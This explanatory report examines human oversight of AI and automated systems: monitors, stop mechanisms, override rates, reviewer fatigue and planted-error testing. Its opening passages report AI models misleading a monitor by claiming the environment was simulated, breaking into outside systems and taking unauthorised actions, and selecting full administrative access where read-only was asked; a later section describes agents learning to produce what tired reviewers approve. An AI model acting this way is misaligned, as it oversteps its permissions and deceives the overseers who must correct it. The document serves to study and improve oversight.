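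A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tested one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. This supports the design of auto mode in Claude Code, which ignores the agent's explanations and would have refused 66 percent of the same actions. But removing the reasoning can hide a problem. In another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not described it, and auto mode would have refused only 7 percent of the actions.

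Someone who notices a problem needs a way to stop the agent without its cooperation. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could use, the model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time if it had taken three more steps since then. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

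The objection is strongest against a stop button that nobody is watching over, but even a late stop can limit the damage. UK AISI's staff ended the activity after three days, which they could not have done without a way to shut down the runs. The agent may also need a way to stop on its own. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found that it could no longer reach its target and tried to abandon the task. It could not, and it went on to break into outside systems and tried to abandon the task seven more times.

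## Review arrangements that let a person change the outcome

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute could shut down their test agents within an hour, but for three days they did not know they had a reason to. Polish caseworkers interviewed the people they classified and could reject the software's choice, but they seldom rejected it and had to give a reason when they did. The table compares these cases with the others.

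| Who kept control | What they could change | What they could see | How often they overruled | Whether outcomes improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters who had seen the model err (MBA applicants) | Whether to use the model at all | The model's eight facts and its past errors | 76% rejected the model | No: average error 26.6 percentiles, against the model's 22.1 |
| Forecasters with an adjustable model (test scores) | Each forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | The model's nine facts and its forecasts | Unknown; average change 4.7 percentiles | Yes, because more people used the model |
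| Office workers with lottery tickets | Which ticket they held | The picture on the ticket | Nothing to overrule | No: every ticket had the same odds |
| Principals in the project game | Who ran the project | The payoffs, but not the agent's effort | No machine to overrule | No: they accepted an average payoff about 7% lower |
| Hiring managers | Whom to hire | The test rating and their own impressions | 22% of possible exceptions | Probably not: managers who overruled more hired people who left sooner |
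| Bail judges | Release or detention | Two scores and a report on the defendant | 18% of recommendations | No, for about 90% of judges |
| Child-welfare screeners | Whether to investigate | The score, the call and county records | 34% of flagged cases | Probably, where a fault had made scores too low; otherwise unknown |
| Doctors classifying heart sounds | The classification | The recording and the AI's answer | 58% of answers in the last set, when all were wrong | Worse than the AI while it worked, better once it failed |
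| Polish caseworkers | The person's profile | The interview and records, but not the formula | Under 4% | Unknown: nobody had an independent measure of the right profile |
| Programmers approving commands | Whether a command ran | Usually a single line of code | 3% of prompts | Unknown in real work; testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| UK staff testing AI agents | Whether the runs continued | Security alerts, with no live monitoring | One shutdown, after three days | Yes, but only after 19 unauthorised actions |

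An audit cited by EDPS found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. Neither this figure nor the override rates in the table show how carefully people checked. People improved on a system's answers most clearly when it had failed or was using wrong information, and when they had other evidence.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

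In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person can reduce risk only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A person has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button doesn't work or the workplace ignores objections. According to EDPS, some managers in Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides, which in practice took away a power caseworkers formally had.

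Someone with epistemic access knows enough about the situation to act to reduce the risk, even if their knowledge is incomplete. That includes knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. The UK testers had causal power from the start but lacked epistemic access until the alert.

Self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out, requires attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. Approval fatigue is a similar problem, and telling people to concentrate will not solve it if the job causes it.

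A reviewer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests. Employers can undermine these intentions. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. EDPS also describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. These professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first.

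Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. A reviewer who lacks any one of these should therefore not take the blame for a failure. People seem to sense this. In an experiment on overseeing drones, reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

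The conditions do not specify how much power or knowledge is sufficient, because this varies with the task. An organisation therefore cannot establish that its oversight works by ticking off all four. Gaube and colleagues add that effectiveness depends on whether the errors are detectable, and some may not be, however able and willing the reviewer is.

### How supervising agents may weaken the supervisor

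A reviewer who meets all four conditions at first may no longer meet them a year later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent takes over more of the work, the people supervising it get less practice and lose track of what it is doing. They then have less basis for judging its requests and approve them more quickly.

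Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could become a feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. These would make careful review even harder and lead to more approvals of the same kind. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval is an unreliable sign of correctness.

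The paper argues for a position without testing it. Much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, and the loop is a possibility inferred from separate findings. Endoscopists' detection rates fell after they began using AI, which fits the argument, but the study that found this could not rule out other causes.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to approve actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which suggests some adaptation but doesn't show that they catch more of its errors.

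Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs would solve the problem, but point out that a person needs attention and skill to use an explanation, and they think agents erode both. They also doubt that better-aligned agents will soon make oversight unnecessary, partly because developers often train agents on human approval, which is unreliable if the people giving it are no longer checking.

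Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies: making people think before they approve, choosing which decisions need approval, monitoring how reviewers behave, training them, scheduling breaks and rotations, and keeping the reviewer's role separate from anyone who benefits from approval. The last is difficult with a coding agent because the programmer who has to check its commands is usually the person who wants the task finished. They recommend combining several remedies, including some that work even when reviewers no longer notice their own lapses, such as compulsory breaks.

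### Choosing what a person reviews

The simplest way to protect a reviewer's attention is to ask for it only when an action is severe or hard to undo. Anthropic's testers did better early in a session, so fewer requests should help, though perhaps not enough. Review sessions could also be shorter. EU rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time.

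When people review only some actions, a serious one can get through unseen if it is sorted wrongly. The type of action does not always show how serious it is. Anthropic describes a case where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the account. A filter that treated all access requests as routine would have let this through. The automated check in Claude Code caught it by comparing the role with the request.

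People can also approve a plan and set limits before the work begins. Claude Code users question plans far more often than individual commands, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Approving a plan is safer if software enforces its limits, for example by blocking payments above $100 or changes outside one folder. Claude Code's automated check should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside site. To run one, the user has to leave auto mode or enter the command personally. But strict limits stop some useful work, and no one can foresee every limit that will be needed.

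Bounded adjustment, which limits how far people can change each answer, led many forecasters to use a better model. But it also restricts a reviewer who knows something important, like the teacher who could raise a badly wrong forecast by only two percentiles. An organisation could allow a larger change when the reviewer identifies a fact that the system lacks, and check later whether such changes were right.

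Designers can also divide cases between people and the machine. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which a system gives a set of possible answers instead of one. Designers choose how often the set must contain the correct answer, for example at least 95 percent of the time. Suppose a system classifies photographs of skin conditions. If its set contains only eczema, the system decides alone. If the set contains eczema and psoriasis, a doctor chooses between them. In some tasks, people have been more accurate when they had to choose from the set.

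But a doctor who has to choose from the set can't correct the system when the set omits the right answer, which may happen in up to one case in 20. The 95 percent guarantee also holds only while new cases resemble those the designers used to calibrate the system. If the system starts to assign high probability to wrong answers, its sets may shrink to a single wrong answer, and the doctor will never see those cases.

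### Giving reviewers something to check against

A reviewer who relies on the system's own account of its work may only be checking whether the account is persuasive. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, the analysts also recommended whether to continue a policy. The agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82 percent of these recommendations, compared with 61 percent from always guessing the more common recommendation. Yet more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. Asking reviewers is therefore a poor way to find out whether a system has influenced them.

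Explanations can make people's decisions less accurate. EDPS cites a study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

Independent evidence includes an agent's raw action log, a family's original records, or a call to the customer concerned. Getting it takes time, and sometimes it does not exist, as when a radiologist and an AI read the same scan. A reviewer who decides before seeing the system's answer provides an independent opinion but no new facts, and deciding first did not help the doctors overall in the heart-sound experiment.

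A second reviewer can also help, especially if neither reviewer sees the other's answer. Suppose two people each catch 30 percent of errors, wrongly override 4 percent of correct outputs, and make their mistakes independently. If either can block an output, they catch 51 percent of errors and wrongly override 7.8 percent of correct outputs. The real gain would probably be smaller, because both are likely to miss the same difficult errors. The organisation also pays for twice as much staff time.

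An organisation that can't review every decision in advance can later audit a random sample, including decisions that no one reviewed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether a person reviewed each sampled output, what defects it had, and whether anyone found them during review, afterwards or only once the output was in use. These records would show what reviewers miss as well as what they catch. EDPS warns that an audit may come after the harm, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample get no correction. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is unsure.

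Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without the system to preserve the skills that all these arrangements depend on, but no experiment described so far has shown that it prevents a decline. Such practice may also deprive some patients or customers of the system's help. Practising on old cases with known outcomes avoids this problem and lets reviewers learn from their mistakes. Sterz and colleagues write that training people on examples of a system's errors can make them better at recognising such errors later.

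### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Airports can measure whether screeners catch rare threats by using software that adds X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of some passengers' bags, typically between 1 and 4 percent of them. This method is called threat image projection. A screener who suspects something presses a button and immediately learns whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to suggestions for radar operators and factory inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

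The EDPS suggests similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest them for people who supervise agents. An office could insert wrong recommendations into a caseworker's queue and remove them before they affected anyone. The tests would give reviewers practice and feedback, which they rarely get when real errors are uncommon.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It measured the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the differences between screeners that reflects real differences in performance rather than luck. Around 100 images per screener usually gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. When a score has consequences for an individual, experts recommend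 at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. If an office planted errors at the airport's rate of 2.9 percent, a caseworker would have to review about 7,400 cases to see 214 of them.

The scores also predicted how well screeners found real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle through in their baggage. Screeners found the item in 79 percent of 1,184 such tests. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent higher odds of finding a real item. But screeners detected planted images more often than real items, so a score of 90 percent does not mean that a screener will find 90 percent of real items.

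Suppose an agency plants 200 errors among its reviewers' cases and they catch 60. The estimated catch rate is 60/200, or 30 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.064.

The true rate for errors of this kind is therefore probably between about 24 and 36 percent. Halving this margin of error would take four times as many planted errors. If 20 reviewers saw ten errors each, the result would describe the group reasonably well but not any individual reviewer. For a reviewer who caught three out of ten, the margin would be about 28 percentage points either way.

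The agency also needs the false override rate, so it should insert outputs it knows are correct. If reviewers override 40 out of 1,000, the rate is 4 percent, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The catch rate is then 7.5 times the false override rate, so by the override condition, review raises accuracy only if the system is right less than about 88 percent of the time. Given the margins of error in both rates, that threshold could be from about 82 to 93 percent. If the system is right 98 percent of the time, these reviewers would lower accuracy, and the agency should keep them only if a missed error is at least 6.5 times as harmful as a false override.

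Audits of real decisions can check these estimates but are inefficient when errors are rare. With the same reviewers and the 98 percent system, an audit of 500 accepted outputs would find only about seven missed errors. Auditing the overrides is easier because there are fewer of them.

### Suspicious reviewers and unrealistic tests

If a test counts only caught errors, people can score well by objecting to everything. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports the results of a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. In more than 40,000 plays, 35.2 percent of players caught every threat, but only 20.8 percent did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. About a third of the commands were threats, far more than in real work, so the figures are a poor guide to how programmers behave.

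The solution is to score false overrides as well. *Reliable Measurements of Threat Detection* (2003) recommends a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell threats from harmless items from a general readiness to object:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into its distance from 50 percent on a bell curve, in standard deviations. A reviewer who catches 30 percent of errors and wrongly overrides 4 percent of correct outputs has a d′ of about 1.2. One who catches 60 percent but wrongly overrides 25 percent has a d′ of about 0.9. The second reviewer catches twice as many errors but is worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

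In airport screening, false alarms have proved harder to measure than missed threats. Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false alarm rate, partly because screeners reject many real bags for legitimate reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid. They suggest inserting complete images of bags, some of them known to be harmless. An office can likewise insert recommendations known to be correct and count how often reviewers reject them.

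*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 studies of people making decisions with AI and warns that the way researchers motivate participants can influence the results. An employer that paid a bonus for each planted error caught would encourage needless overrides unless it also deducted money for them.

The objection that planted errors may not resemble real ones is harder to answer. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged 34 percent to contain a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. The unrealistic images were mostly of items projected onto loose objects in a tray, where 65 percent were unrealistic, compared with 8 percent for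 items projected onto bags.

Careful designers can therefore make planted errors fairly realistic. An agency could plant real mistakes found in its own audits of the system, and replace them before reviewers learn to recognise them. Planting the same errors under two arrangements could also show which one works better, even if the tests overstate both catch rates. But an agency cannot plant an error it has not imagined. Nobody in Allegheny County, for example, would have thought to test screeners on scores that counted a family's earlier reports as zero.

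Mitchell and colleagues warn that such testing is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the data for other purposes, such as performance reviews. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. An agency can tell whether its arrangement works from the group's results alone, without ranking anyone.
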